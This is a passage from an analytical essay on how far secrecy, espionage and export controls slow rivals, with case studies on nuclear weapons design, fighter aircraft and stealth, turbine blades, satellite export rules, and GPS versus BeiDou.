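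MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who said that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had about 50 to 70 good designers. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft and given up. Many of the designers had a motive to stress experience, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the need for experience was an argument against it. They had also spent their careers on compact, highly refined weapons that leave little margin for error. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

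Britain took five years to duplicate the American bomb, longer than the original had taken, even though more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory after the United States ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, but nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The planners had expected the whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 non-industrial staff. The team eventually changed the design, and it used adhesive tape to fill gaps between explosive blocks that had shrunk unevenly.

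Livermore is a weaker example because it deliberately tried a new material in its first two tests, in 1953, instead of copying a proven design. Both tests failed even though the laboratory had access to all of Los Alamos's documents, and one explosion was too weak to bring down the tower holding the bomb.

Some states succeeded without such contact, which challenges the argument. France and China seem to have had no designer who had worked on a successful bomb elsewhere. Soviet advisers in China revealed so little that their hosts remembered them as "mute monks", although the Chinese did recover useful data from papers the advisers had shredded. Both countries' first tests worked, as did those of the Soviet Union and Britain. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this counts against a strong version of their thesis, since countries don't have to inherit tacit knowledge if several have created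 it themselves.

They reply that creating it took a long time. Every later programme appears to have lasted longer than the Manhattan Project, and China's took about nine years. But that time includes producing plutonium or enriched uranium, which is usually the larger task, so nobody can say how long the design alone would have taken. Pakistan provides a partial test, because China reportedly gave it both a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), writes that the gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme, and concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme without stopping it.

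The obstacle has also shrunk with time. By the 1990s anyone could buy computers as fast as those the weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, and civilian nuclear power had trained people in many of the relevant skills. Yet Iraq had no bomb by 1991, despite buying a great deal of specialised equipment abroad. One reason was a shortage of skilled people. Another was that Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq to rely on the harder route of separating uranium.

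### The cost of secret inventions

Secrecy also keeps information from the leading country's own engineers. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) measured this effect for the Second World War, when the US Patent Office placed more than 11,000 applications, roughly one in 25, under secrecy orders. They covered subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who received an order got no patent until it ended, could not disclose the invention without permission, and had no right of appeal. Breaking the order could mean two years in prison.

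Officials tended to choose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would mislead. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions stayed secret. The government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. Gross compared each group with open patents of the same year and technical class, and left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most of them stayed secret.

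Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent, a sign that another invention had built on them, than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. The difference was concentrated in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so long secrecy seems to have prevented early follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the ideas. Gross found no such effect for firms with government research contracts, which could ask for permission to share secret inventions with suppliers.

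The firms that received the most secrecy orders also moved their patenting out of the affected fields. This shift lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without a government contract. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped filing patents. To measure commercial use, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from chemical patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. Du Pont is only one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job.

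The orders did keep inventions out of print. Until 1945, new words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in books and the text of open patents than other new words were. In 1945 their use jumped. This is good evidence that the inventions had not leaked to the public, but it can't detect espionage, because Fuchs's diagram would have left no trace in books or open patents.

The results also suggest that sharing secrets among contractors kept secrecy from reducing their follow-on invention. But sharing secrets more widely gives spies more chances to obtain them. Los Alamos needed thousands of people to build the bomb, and three of them were passing its secrets to Moscow.

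### Where to draw the line in universities

The same trade-off came up in the early 1980s, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining military technology from American campuses. A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, examined the problem in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but found that very little of it had come from universities and open scientific communication. Scientists had an obvious stake in that finding, but it fits the nuclear record, in which the published physics was the easy part of building a bomb.

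The panel recommended no restrictions of any kind on the great majority of university research. It would allow them only where a technology met four conditions together:

- It is developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
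- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For the few projects that met all four conditions but did not justify classification, the panel proposed lighter rules. The government could bar nationals of certain countries from research it funded, and the funding agency could see a manuscript when the author sent it to a journal and ask for changes. Like the Bucy Report, the panel preferred restricting production techniques to restricting basic science. The fourth condition tests premise 2.

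## Fighter aircraft: copying, espionage and stealth

Aircraft are harder to hide than bomb designs. They crash, make forced landings and go on sale, so a rival can often examine the finished product. In the 1940s, examining an aircraft was nearly enough for a rival to catch up.

### A copied bomber and a purchased engine

During the Second World War the United States turned down Soviet requests for the B-29, its most advanced bomber. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft. Tupolev's bureau took one B-29 apart and measured the pieces, flew the second and kept the third intact for reference. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, less than two years after Stalin's order and 56 months after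 the B-29 did.

Copying still took a lot of engineering. American aluminium sheet came in thicknesses measured in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled theirs in millimetres, so the designers had to recalculate the structure piece by piece. Soviet factories also had to learn to make new radar and gun-control equipment, but they already built large aircraft and could handle the rest of the work. By the time the Tu-4 entered service in 1949, the United States had the much larger B-36 and was testing a jet bomber, the B-47.

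The Soviet Union bought its best early jet engine from Britain. In 1946 Britain's Labour government, which wanted trade and better relations, let Rolls-Royce sell Moscow a few dozen engines, including the Nene, then one of the most powerful in the world. Soviet engines based on captured German designs gave less than half its thrust. Soviet engineers copied the Nene without a licence, found a substitute for the heat-resistant alloy in its turbine blades, and had their version in production by 1948.

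The engine went into the MiG-15 fighter, which appeared over Korea in November 1950 and outclassed every Western fighter there until the American F-86 arrived the next month. A year later, losses to MiGs forced the Americans to stop daylight B-29 raids. Soviet designers were developing their own jet engines, so a British refusal would probably have delayed them by a few years at most, but the Korean War began only four years after the sale.

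### What the stealth equations left out

Stealth spread far more slowly, even though a Soviet physicist published much of the theory before anyone built an aircraft with it. A radar finds an aircraft by the energy that bounces back. Engineers express the strength of the echo as a radar cross-section, σ, which is the size of an ideal reflector that would return the same signal. The signal weakens with the square of the distance on the way out and again on the way back, so the range R at which a given radar can detect the aircraft follows

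R ∝ σ^(1/4).

Halving the range therefore requires cutting σ to a sixteenth, and cutting the range to a tenth requires a 10,000-fold reduction. In The Diplomat, Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare the cross-section of the F-117, the first American stealth attack aircraft, to a golf ball and that of the later F-22 fighter to a metal marble. If the marble is 16 millimetres wide, the F-22's echo is about a seventh as strong as the F-117's, and a radar would detect it at roughly 60% of the distance.

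Most of the reduction comes from the aircraft's shape. A flat panel tilted away from the radar reflects the beam elsewhere, as a mirror would. Much of what still comes back is weak scattering from the panel's edges, which older methods calculated poorly. In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method that accounted for the edges by adding a correction for the electric currents near them to the reflection from the surfaces. The US Air Force translated his book in 1971. A few years later Denys Overholser, a mathematician at Lockheed, used the method in a computer program that predicted the echo of a whole aircraft, so designers could compare shapes before building them.

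Even with Ufimtsev's equations, Lockheed still had most of the work to do. Its computers could only handle flat panels, which is why the F-117 looks like a cut gemstone. This shape is so unstable that a computer has to correct the aircraft's flight constantly, and the software for this drew on more than twenty years of earlier work, according to Gilli and Gilli. Designers also needed materials that absorb radar waves without making the aircraft fly worse. An early attempt to put such material on the U-2 spy plane led to a crash that killed the pilot, as the Gillis recount in The Diplomat.

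Manufacturing tolerances were just as strict. Three screw heads protruding less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low radar signature. Throughout the aircraft's life, maintenance crews must restore the coating and seal the gaps each time they open a panel.

The F-117 entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988. Many people had guessed that it existed. In 1986 the model company Testor sold a kit of an imaginary "F-19" stealth fighter, whose smooth curves looked nothing like the real aircraft. Secrecy still protected the design after the aircraft's existence and underlying principle were more or less known. Russia, Ufimtsev's own country, did not put a stealth fighter, the Su-57, into service until 2020, 37 years after the F-117.

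### A wreck, an engineer and a hacking ring

On 27 March 1999 a Serbian battery shot down an F-117 with a Soviet missile of 1960s design. Russia and China examined the wreckage, which gave them samples of the coating and structure. However, the F-117's design dated from the 1970s, and newer American stealth aircraft already used curved surfaces instead of flat panels.

Spies offered more recent knowledge. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the propulsion system of the B-2 stealth bomber, travelled to China between 2003 and 2005 and designed an exhaust nozzle that made a Chinese cruise missile harder to detect by its heat. An American court sentenced him to 32 years in prison in 2011. His case fits the view that a defector can pass on only part of the know-how behind a modern weapon, because it is spread across many people. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later American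 stealth fighter. Gowadia gave China a working component, in his own speciality, for a much simpler machine than a bomber.

Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman living in Canada, helped two hackers in China steal files on the F-22, the F-35 and the C-17 military transport between 2008 and 2014. He told them whose computers to break into and translated what they found. They took about 630,000 files on the C-17 alone. Su pleaded guilty in 2016 and received a 46-month prison sentence. China's own large transport, the Y-20, first flew in 2013 after several years of development, so the stolen files could have helped more with details and testing than with the basic design. The Y-20 entered service in 2016, 21 years after the C-17.

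Analysts disagree about how much espionage helped China develop its J-20 stealth fighter. Lewis (2014), in *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, told a congressional commission that the aircraft would probably have taken years longer without it. He cited the F-117 wreckage, a theft of stealth research in 2002 and the loss of F-35 data in 2007. Gilli and Gilli count break-ins in 2007, 2009 and 2011 that yielded about fifty terabytes, but think the benefit was small. The J-20 first flew in January 2011, so the 2011 theft came too late to shape the prototype, and the 2009 theft probably did too. Both could still have helped with later versions.

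*The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) reports that the CIA judged in 1985 that stolen Western technology could shorten a Soviet weapons project by up to five years at an early stage and up to two years at an advanced one. These are maximum figures from an agency that was warning about the problem. Even so, cutting five years from a twenty-year project would be substantial.

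### Keeping the F-22 from allies

Congress has barred exports of the F-22 to every country, including allies, since the 1998 defence budget. The provision, called the Obey amendment after the congressman who proposed it, forbids the government to spend money approving a sale. Japan wanted the F-22 but had to settle for the F-35.

There was some reason to worry that allies and partners would share technology with China. Gilli and Gilli write that Israel helped China with fire control, avionics and radar in the 1980s, and that Pakistan gave China access to American F-16 fighters. But the hackers who took stealth designs from American networks did not need an ally's help. In the route model, the export ban blocked one route but left a quicker one open, and there is no good evidence that the ban lengthened the American lead.

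The ban may also have made the F-22 fleet smaller. The United States stopped production in 2011, mainly to save money, and foreign orders might have kept the factory going. In 2017 the Air Force estimated that restarting production would cost about $10 billion. For Gilli and Gilli this is the hardest test of their argument about complexity, because even the country that built the F-22 could not cheaply copy it six years after production stopped. The Air Force now has 185 F-22s, only 143 of which are for combat rather than training and testing (Newdick, 2026, *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*).

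### Why samples of turbine blades were not enough

Cooling air and a ceramic coating keep the blades of a fighter engine from melting, but the metal is still so hot that it slowly stretches as the blade spins. Ordinary metal is made of many small crystals and tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between them. A blade grown as a single crystal has no such boundaries, so it can run hotter, and a hotter engine gives more thrust for its size. American companies developed single-crystal blades in the 1970s.

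To make a single-crystal turbine blade, a foundry pours molten nickel alloy into a ceramic mould on a chilled plate, then slowly draws the mould out of the furnace so that the metal freezes from the bottom up. Many crystals start to grow at the plate, but a narrow spiral passage lets only one through, which fills the rest of the mould. If the mould moves too fast or the temperature drifts, stray crystals form and the blade is scrapped. The fragile ceramic core that leaves room for the cooling channels can also crack or shift.

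A rival who has such a blade can measure its shape, chemical composition and crystal direction, but cannot tell from it how fast the mould moved, how the furnace temperature varied, how long the heat treatment lasted or how many blades the maker rejected for each good one. A laboratory may therefore produce one good blade long before a factory can produce thousands. Trud's *Китай направи пробив*, a Bulgarian newspaper report that relies on Military Watch Magazine, describes achieving consistent quality in mass-produced single-crystal blades as a main obstacle late in the development of the WS-15, China's newest fighter engine.

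China's earlier purchase of a British engine shows that absorbing a technology can be slow even with the seller's help. In 1975 Rolls-Royce licensed China to build the Spey, a jet engine from the 1960s, and supplied drawings and training. Chinese workers assembled a few engines within about five years, but China did not certify a fully home-made version until around 2003. Cheung and colleagues call the acquisition "painstaking and at times baffling". For years China had little money for the project and no aircraft ready to use the engine, so part of the delay was unrelated to metallurgy. Still, the process took nearly three decades with Rolls-Royce's permission, compared with the roughly two years the Soviet Union had needed to put a Rolls-Royce engine into production without it.

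### Germany's battleships and China's stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli compared China's effort to match the F-22 with Germany's effort to match HMS Dreadnought because China should have had the easier task. If globalisation and hacking had made copying easier, China should have caught up faster than Germany did.

| | Germany, 1890–1916 | China, from 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the economy | 88% | 3,092% (to 2017) |
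| Military spending | Doubled | Rose about tenfold (to 2017) |
| Foreign know-how | Limited access, little used | Licences, joint ventures, purchases and large-scale espionage |
| Result | Matched the Dreadnought in three to five years | Still behind the F-22 after about twenty |

For the ships, they compared speed, armour, guns and fire control, the equipment for aiming at long range. German companies were making modern turbines by 1910–11, and six inches of German armour stopped about as much as eight inches of British armour. For the aircraft, they compared stealth, engines, avionics, cost and time. They judged that the J-20's sides, rear and canards were too visible to radar. They also took the canards, the small wings ahead of the main ones, as a sign of poor design. The J-20's engines were weak, and a more powerful one exploded on the ground in 2015.

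A J-20 also cost an estimated $100–120 million, compared with about $143 million for an F-22. That makes it 16 to 30% cheaper, although the article puts the saving at 14 to 20%. Either saving is modest for a country that had so much foreign help.

Farley objected that the Dreadnought only rearranged existing technology. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that the F-22 did much the same, since it combined improved versions of the stealth, engines and sensors that earlier American aircraft had used.

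A bigger problem is that the two results are measured from different starting points. Germany's three to five years count from the Dreadnought, while China's twenty count from the start of its own project in the late 1990s, before the F-22 was in service. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and the J-20 in 2017, a gap of only 12 years. The F-22 took about twenty years to develop, so it is fairer to conclude that China, despite its advantages, took about as long as the United States and produced a worse aircraft. The evidence for the J-20 is also weaker, because outsiders had to judge it from photographs, anonymous sources and Chinese press reports, whereas the German guns proved effective in battle.

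### The J-20 since the forecast

In 2019, Gilli and Gilli did not expect American superiority to end soon. They cited an assessment that China's engines lagged by one or two generations and were unlikely to narrow the gap soon. The engines have since improved a great deal. The first J-20s used Russian AL-31s, but Janes (2021) reported that observers had seen new aircraft with the Chinese WS-10C from about September 2019. By 2024, all of China's main combat types had domestic engines, according to TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines* (2024).

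The WS-15, the engine China had always intended for the J-20, took longer. In March 2023 a manager at a Chinese materials institute said it was in serial production, according to Aviation Week's *China May Have Flown J-20 With Domestic WS-15 Engines*. In January 2026 the manufacturer published a picture of an upgraded version, the J-20A, in factory primer and apparently with WS-15s. Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) gives the engine's thrust as 161 to 180 kilonewtons, compared with a little over 156 for the F-22's F119. But the F119 can swivel its exhaust to turn the aircraft more sharply, which the WS-15 seems unable to do.

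China has caught up on thrust, more than thirty years after it began work on the WS-15 engine and about twenty after the F-22 entered service. Nobody outside China knows how long the WS-15 runs between overhauls, and earlier Chinese engines were unreliable. The Chinese engines in the J-11, a copy of Russia's Su-27, at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original.

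China's J-20 fleet has grown even faster than the aircraft has improved. Western sources counted about 50 J-20s at the end of 2019, and The Aviationist (2025) reported the 300th in September 2025. Andreas Rupprecht, who tracks Chinese military aircraft, told Newdick that China had probably taken delivery of about 500 by mid-2026. The last two figures don't fit together well, because RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a study from a British defence institute, estimates production at about 120 a year, which would have brought the total to only about 400 by mid-2026. On either count, China has at least twice as many J-20s as the United States has F-22s, and RUSI expects about 1,000 in service by 2030. The United States had roughly 600 stealth aircraft of all types in 2025, but it has to spread them across the world.

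China now leads in air-to-air missiles. RUSI finds that the PL-15, in service since about 2015, and the larger PL-17 outrange their American and European equivalents. In May 2025 Pakistani J-10CE fighters used an export version of the PL-15 to shoot down at least one of India's French-made Rafales. Pakistani officials say the missile was fired from 200 kilometres away. India also lost a Russian-designed Su-30 and possibly two or three other fighters. The battle was the first combat test of the J-10CE and PL-15 together, but it did not test the J-20, because the J-10CE is not a stealth aircraft.

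China has also flown two new tailless fighters, which Western analysts call the J-36 and the J-50. FlightGlobal reports that the Pentagon thinks they could be operational by 2035. An aircraft without a tail relies heavily on its flight-control software, and the Gillis saw the J-20's problems with this software as a sign that its other electronics were weak too. The two new fighters suggest that the software has improved, though test flights don't show how visible the aircraft are to radar.

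The Gillis were right that copying the F-22 would be slow and expensive. They were too pessimistic about the engine, and they compared one aircraft with another, giving little weight to the number of aircraft or to missiles. RUSI concludes that the West can no longer count on its traditional air advantage in the Indo-Pacific.

### Controls or difficulty?

| Capability | Leader, year in service | Rival, year in service | Lag | Rival's main route |
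|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range bomber | B-29, 1944 | Tu-4, 1949 | 5 years | Copying |
| Swept-wing jet fighter | F-86, 1949 | MiG-15, 1949 | None | Buying the engine |
| Any stealth combat aircraft | F-117, 1983 | J-20, 2017 | 34 years | Building, with help from theft and purchases |
| Stealth air-superiority fighter | F-22, 2005 | J-20, 2017 | 12 years, with weaker engines | The same |

Gilli and Gilli's theory predicts the longer lags in the later cases. But the West also guarded stealth much more closely than it had guarded jet engines in 1946, so the table alone cannot show how much of the added lag came from tighter controls and how much from the greater difficulty of copying. Cases in which the owner was willing to sell help separate the two.

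Rolls-Royce taught China to build the Spey engine. Russia sold China kits for the Su-27 and trained Chinese engineers, but China still struggled to make a reliable copy and in 2016 bought 24 of an improved Russian version. No ban held China back in either case, so much of the delay must have come from the difficulty of the technology. The Spey also casts doubt on the route model's assumption that buying stays quick if the seller's engineers teach the buyer. That was true when the Soviet Union bought the Nene engine, but the Spey was more complex and China's industry was weaker, and buying took decades too. A ban on the sale would have gained the leader less than the model suggests.

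Controls matter more as a rival's industry improves, because the rival can then quickly use whatever technology it obtains. China's aircraft industry improved largely through legal trade. Lewis identified foreign investment as the largest source of technology transfer to China. Western companies that had airliner parts made there taught local workers precise machining and welding, skills that carried over to military aircraft. Lewis doubted that the United States could have prevented this, since other countries with aircraft industries would have kept investing.

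American secrecy about finished designs matters less for China's newest weapons. The J-36 has no American original in service to copy, and the PL-15 outranges the missiles it would have been copied from. The United States can still try to withhold the machines, materials and components used to make such weapons, but China now makes even its own fighter engines.

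## Satellites and navigation: export limits and foreign alternatives

Private companies worldwide buy communications satellites, whereas only governments buy stealth fighters. If American export rules drive those companies to a European supplier, the United States loses the sale, and the rival that the rules target may lose nothing. Satellites are therefore a good test of premise 5, that denial harms the leader less than the rival.

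### Three crashes and a fax

In 1988 the United States began to let its companies launch satellites on China's Long March rockets, which were cheap. But helping China with these rockets could also improve its nuclear missiles, which belonged to the same family. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology that runs to 2003, one type of intercontinental missile also served as the booster for three series of Long March rockets. American export licences therefore forbade satellite makers from helping China improve its rockets.

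That condition was hard to keep when the rockets crashed. Two exploded, in December 1992 and January 1995, while carrying satellites made by the American company Hughes. Hughes concluded that the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during ascent, had collapsed, and it wanted China to fix the fault before the next launch. Its engineers helped China correct its calculations of the stresses on the rocket. A Commerce Department official approved the 1995 disclosures because he mistook the fairing for part of the satellite, and later admitted his error, according to the Cox report's chapter on Hughes. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, chaired the congressional committee that wrote the report.

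A third rocket, carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral, tipped over at lift-off on 15 February 1996 and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. China blamed a broken wire in one frame of the guidance unit. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover more launches, so China's launch company asked a Loral executive to chair one. According to the Cox report's chapter on Loral, his committee of Western engineers had no export licence for this work. The engineers objected that the Chinese explanation did not account for the flight data, and named two other places where the fault might be. In May 1996 the committee's secretary faxed their report to Beijing. Chinese engineers tested all three possibilities, ruled out their original explanation and found the fault in one of the other two places.

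American officials disagreed about how much this helped China's missiles. The Defense Department thought the committee had very likely led China to the true cause. In a 1998 review, several agencies concluded only that China may have found it sooner, and they were more concerned that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure. The agencies agreed that any benefit related to the fairing would be to reliability, not to range or accuracy, and the missiles China then had in service did not use fairings. In a reply published by FAS (1999), the Chinese government denied that it had reinforced the fairing at all.

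Between October 1996 and late 2003, China reported 28 successful launches in a row. Even if the earlier rockets had failed only one time in ten, a run that long would have had about a 5% chance at the same failure rate, so the rockets had probably become more reliable. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from American help and how much from China's own work after three public failures.

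### Every satellite a weapon

Commercial satellites had moved from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser rules only in 1996. In the autumn of 1998, before the Cox committee finished its work, Congress voted to move them and all their parts back. The change took effect on 15 March 1999, two months before the committee released its public report.

The new law did not address the actual breach very well, because rockets had stayed on the munitions list throughout and Hughes and Loral had already needed a State Department licence to discuss them. Loral reached a civil settlement of $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing reached one of $32 million in 2003. The new law mainly affected everyone else, since a British or Japanese customer now had to go through the same procedure as the buyer of a missile part. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that Stanford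 University gave up plans to launch a student-built satellite on a Russian rocket because it would have had to register as an arms exporter.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) measured the American share of the market before and after the change.

| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
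| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are the best guide to competitiveness because they are large and expensive. The second row partly reflects the end of a boom in small American satellites for telephone networks such as Iridium.

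Critics of the rules often quote much larger falls in the American share. Via Satellite (2000) reported that American companies won 75% of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites in 1995–99 but 38% in the first seven months of 2000. The Space Review gives an average share of 83% before 1999. Breaking Defense cites a fall from about 70% to under 30% by 2008, and an industry association's estimate of $21 billion in lost revenue over ten years. Some of these figures measure orders, while others measure revenue or "space commerce" in general, and seven months is a short period in a market with so few large orders.

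Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that the decline had other causes. Industry statistics count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order, so much of the fall in 1999–2001 involved satellites ordered under the old rules. The industry also slumped around that time, amid the dot-com crash, the 2001 recession and the bankruptcies of two big American operators, Iridium and Globalstar. The strongest evidence against the critics is that the American share of revenue recovered to 69% in 2013, higher than before the change, while the strict rules were still in force.

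The recovery is good evidence that the rules did not cripple the industry, but weaker evidence that they did no harm, because the revenue figures include satellites for governments and the Pentagon buys from American companies whatever the export rules are. Hoffner also concedes that the share might have been higher without the rules.

Companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the rules cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales in 2003–06. Hoffner puts this at about 17% of the industry's foreign sales, but only around 1% of its total revenue. The State Department refused fewer than 1% of applications, and the companies blamed most of the loss on how long approval took. In BIS's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), exporters estimated that export controls cost them between $988 million and $2 billion in sales in 2009–12. Companies that want looser rules have reason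 to overestimate, but even the highest of these survey figures is far below the industry association's $21 billion.

### "ITAR-free" satellites

A single American component covered by ITAR, the US munitions export rules, let Washington restrict where a foreign satellite was sent. Allies resented this kind of control, as they had during the Cold War. The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by advertising a satellite without any such components. Its customers could launch on a Chinese rocket, and the first did so in April 2005. The European Space Agency paid to develop substitute parts. One project redesigned a star tracker, a camera used to determine which way a satellite is pointing, to remove its American electronics.

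In the 2014 BIS survey, 257 organisations said that American export controls had led foreign customers to avoid buying American products or to design them out of their systems, and 223 said the controls had encouraged competitors to offer "ITAR-free" products. One company described itself as "the supplier of last choice". Some foreign firms that had developed substitutes later sold them in the United States.

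The satellites were Europe's best-known way around the controls, but they depended on American components and so were not ITAR-free. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space had dropped the product line, and it told SpaceNews that American suppliers had been misclassifying their parts as civilian since about 2000. For premise 2, this means that the United States controlled more of the necessary inputs than its critics thought, but did not notice for more than a decade where those inputs were going.

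### The government changes its mind

The *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State, found that treating ordinary satellites as munitions brought "limited national security benefits" and put American companies at a disadvantage. Other countries sold equivalent satellites, and no other spacefaring country treated all commercial satellites as munitions.

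The departments also found that the law made officials monitor the wrong things. When an American satellite went to Russia for launch, the government had to monitor the security of a specially made table that had held the satellite, even after the satellite was on the rocket. It did not have to monitor talks between American and Russian engineers about modifying a Russian engine for a new American launcher.

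They still wanted controls. Even a basic communications satellite could give an inexperienced country its first military network, so they wanted the Commerce Department to keep licensing such exports. They also recommended keeping military satellites, the best imaging satellites and help with foreign launches on the munitions list.

Congress agreed, and a defence act signed in January 2013 ended the requirement to treat every satellite as a munition (Commerce Department rule, 2014). Most of the State Department's matching changes took effect on 10 November 2014 (Federal Register, 2014). The act still barred exporting even the satellites no longer treated as munitions to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, as the Commerce official Kevin Wolf noted in *Space Export Controls Update* (2014). Hoffner thinks this ban made the reform politically possible.

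The answer on Premise 5 therefore differs for each part of the policy. Putting allies' orders under munitions rules lost American companies sales and gave European ones a reason to compete, while China lost little. Keeping American satellites and parts away from China lost the United States one market and badly hurt China's launch business. The Congressional Research Service found no commercial satellite launches there between 2000 and 2003. The United States lost even less by restricting launch know-how, but the Long March rockets had already stopped crashing by the time Congress tightened the rules.

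### Navigation that someone else can switch off

The United States gives the world satellite navigation free of charge through the Global Positioning System (GPS), which its military runs. A GPS receiver measures how long a satellite's signal takes to arrive and multiplies the time by the speed of light, c, to get the distance. It needs at least four satellites, because it has to solve for four unknowns: its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. An error Δt in the timing shifts the distance by

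Δd = c × Δt,

so a satellite clock that is wrong by 100 nanoseconds puts the distance out by 30 metres.

Until 2000 the US military deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal, which left it accurate to about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the errors. This restriction, called Selective Availability, was easy to get around. A station at a known location could measure the error and broadcast a correction, and the US Coast Guard itself ran such a service for ships. During the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon had to switch the errors off because many of its own troops were using civilian receivers.

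President Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, ended the degradation of civilian GPS signals from midnight on 1 May and promised civilians accuracy up to ten times better. In 2007 the government announced that it would buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the ability to degrade the signals, according to its page on *Selective Availability*.

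The European Union nevertheless committed to its own system, Galileo, in March 2002, almost two years after the errors had stopped. It wanted the industry and the jobs, but also a signal that no foreign military could withdraw. Galileo began service in 2016. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) makes a similar case for AI, urging American allies to hedge against losing access to American AI.

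Two incidents in the 1990s helped prompt China to build its own system, BeiDou. In 1993 the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* was stranded in the Indian Ocean for 24 days during a stand-off with the United States, which China accused of jamming the ship's GPS. Work on an independent system began the next year, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou And Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation*. In 1996 China fired three missiles into the sea near Taiwan and lost track of two. Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent* reports that a retired Chinese military official blamed American interference with GPS and called the episode an "unforgettable humiliation".

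The official was anonymous, and no independent evidence confirms the story. Chan's article also misdates a proposal on relations with Beijing, which Taiwan's president made in 1999, not 1996. More importantly, the project is older than either incident. Beijing Review (2009) dates the idea to 1983 and official approval to 1986. The original design used two satellites, with the Earth's surface as the third reference for fixing a position. The incidents therefore can't explain why China started the project, though they may explain why it went on to build a global system.

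China launched the first BeiDou satellites in 2000 and finished the global system in 2020, 25 years after GPS became fully operational. American controls contributed little to that long lead. China could use GPS throughout, which made its own system less urgent for civilian purposes. The Taipei Times (2018) cites a congressional commission's estimate that BeiDou would cost $9–10.6 billion by 2020, so China bore far more of the financial cost than the United States did. But the United States lost the ability to leave China's forces without satellite navigation in a war by denying them GPS. Promising never to deny them GPS probably would not have preserved that ability, since no army would want to depend on an enemy's signal.

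BeiDou is now at least roughly equal to GPS. *GPS & China's "Unforgettable Humiliation"*, from the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, calls the Chinese system superior in many respects. The commission's figures were less clear-cut. They put BeiDou's expected accuracy at a metre or better with ground support, compared with 2.2 metres for ordinary GPS and a few centimetres for GPS with similar support.

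### The NASA ban and the Chinese space station

In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless a law specifically allowed it. The rule is known as the Wolf Amendment, after Congressman Frank Wolf, who also helped keep the satellite embargo in place during the later reform. China finished its own space station, Tiangong, in late 2022, and critics often describe it as a result of the ban.

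China was not relying on cooperation with NASA to build a space station when the Wolf Amendment restricted that cooperation in 2011. It had adopted a three-step plan for human spaceflight in 1992, with a space station as the third step. It put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003 and launched a small test laboratory in September 2011, only five months after the amendment passed, so its engineers must have built most of the laboratory beforehand.

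The criticism is harder to dismiss if it also covers the years before 2011, because China was never a partner in the International Space Station. If the United States had brought it in during the early 2000s, China might have built its own station later or made it smaller. It might equally have run its own station and learned from it, as Russia had. Either way, the ban did not create the American lead, because Americans had been living on the international station for more than ten years when Congress passed it.

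### Cheap rockets

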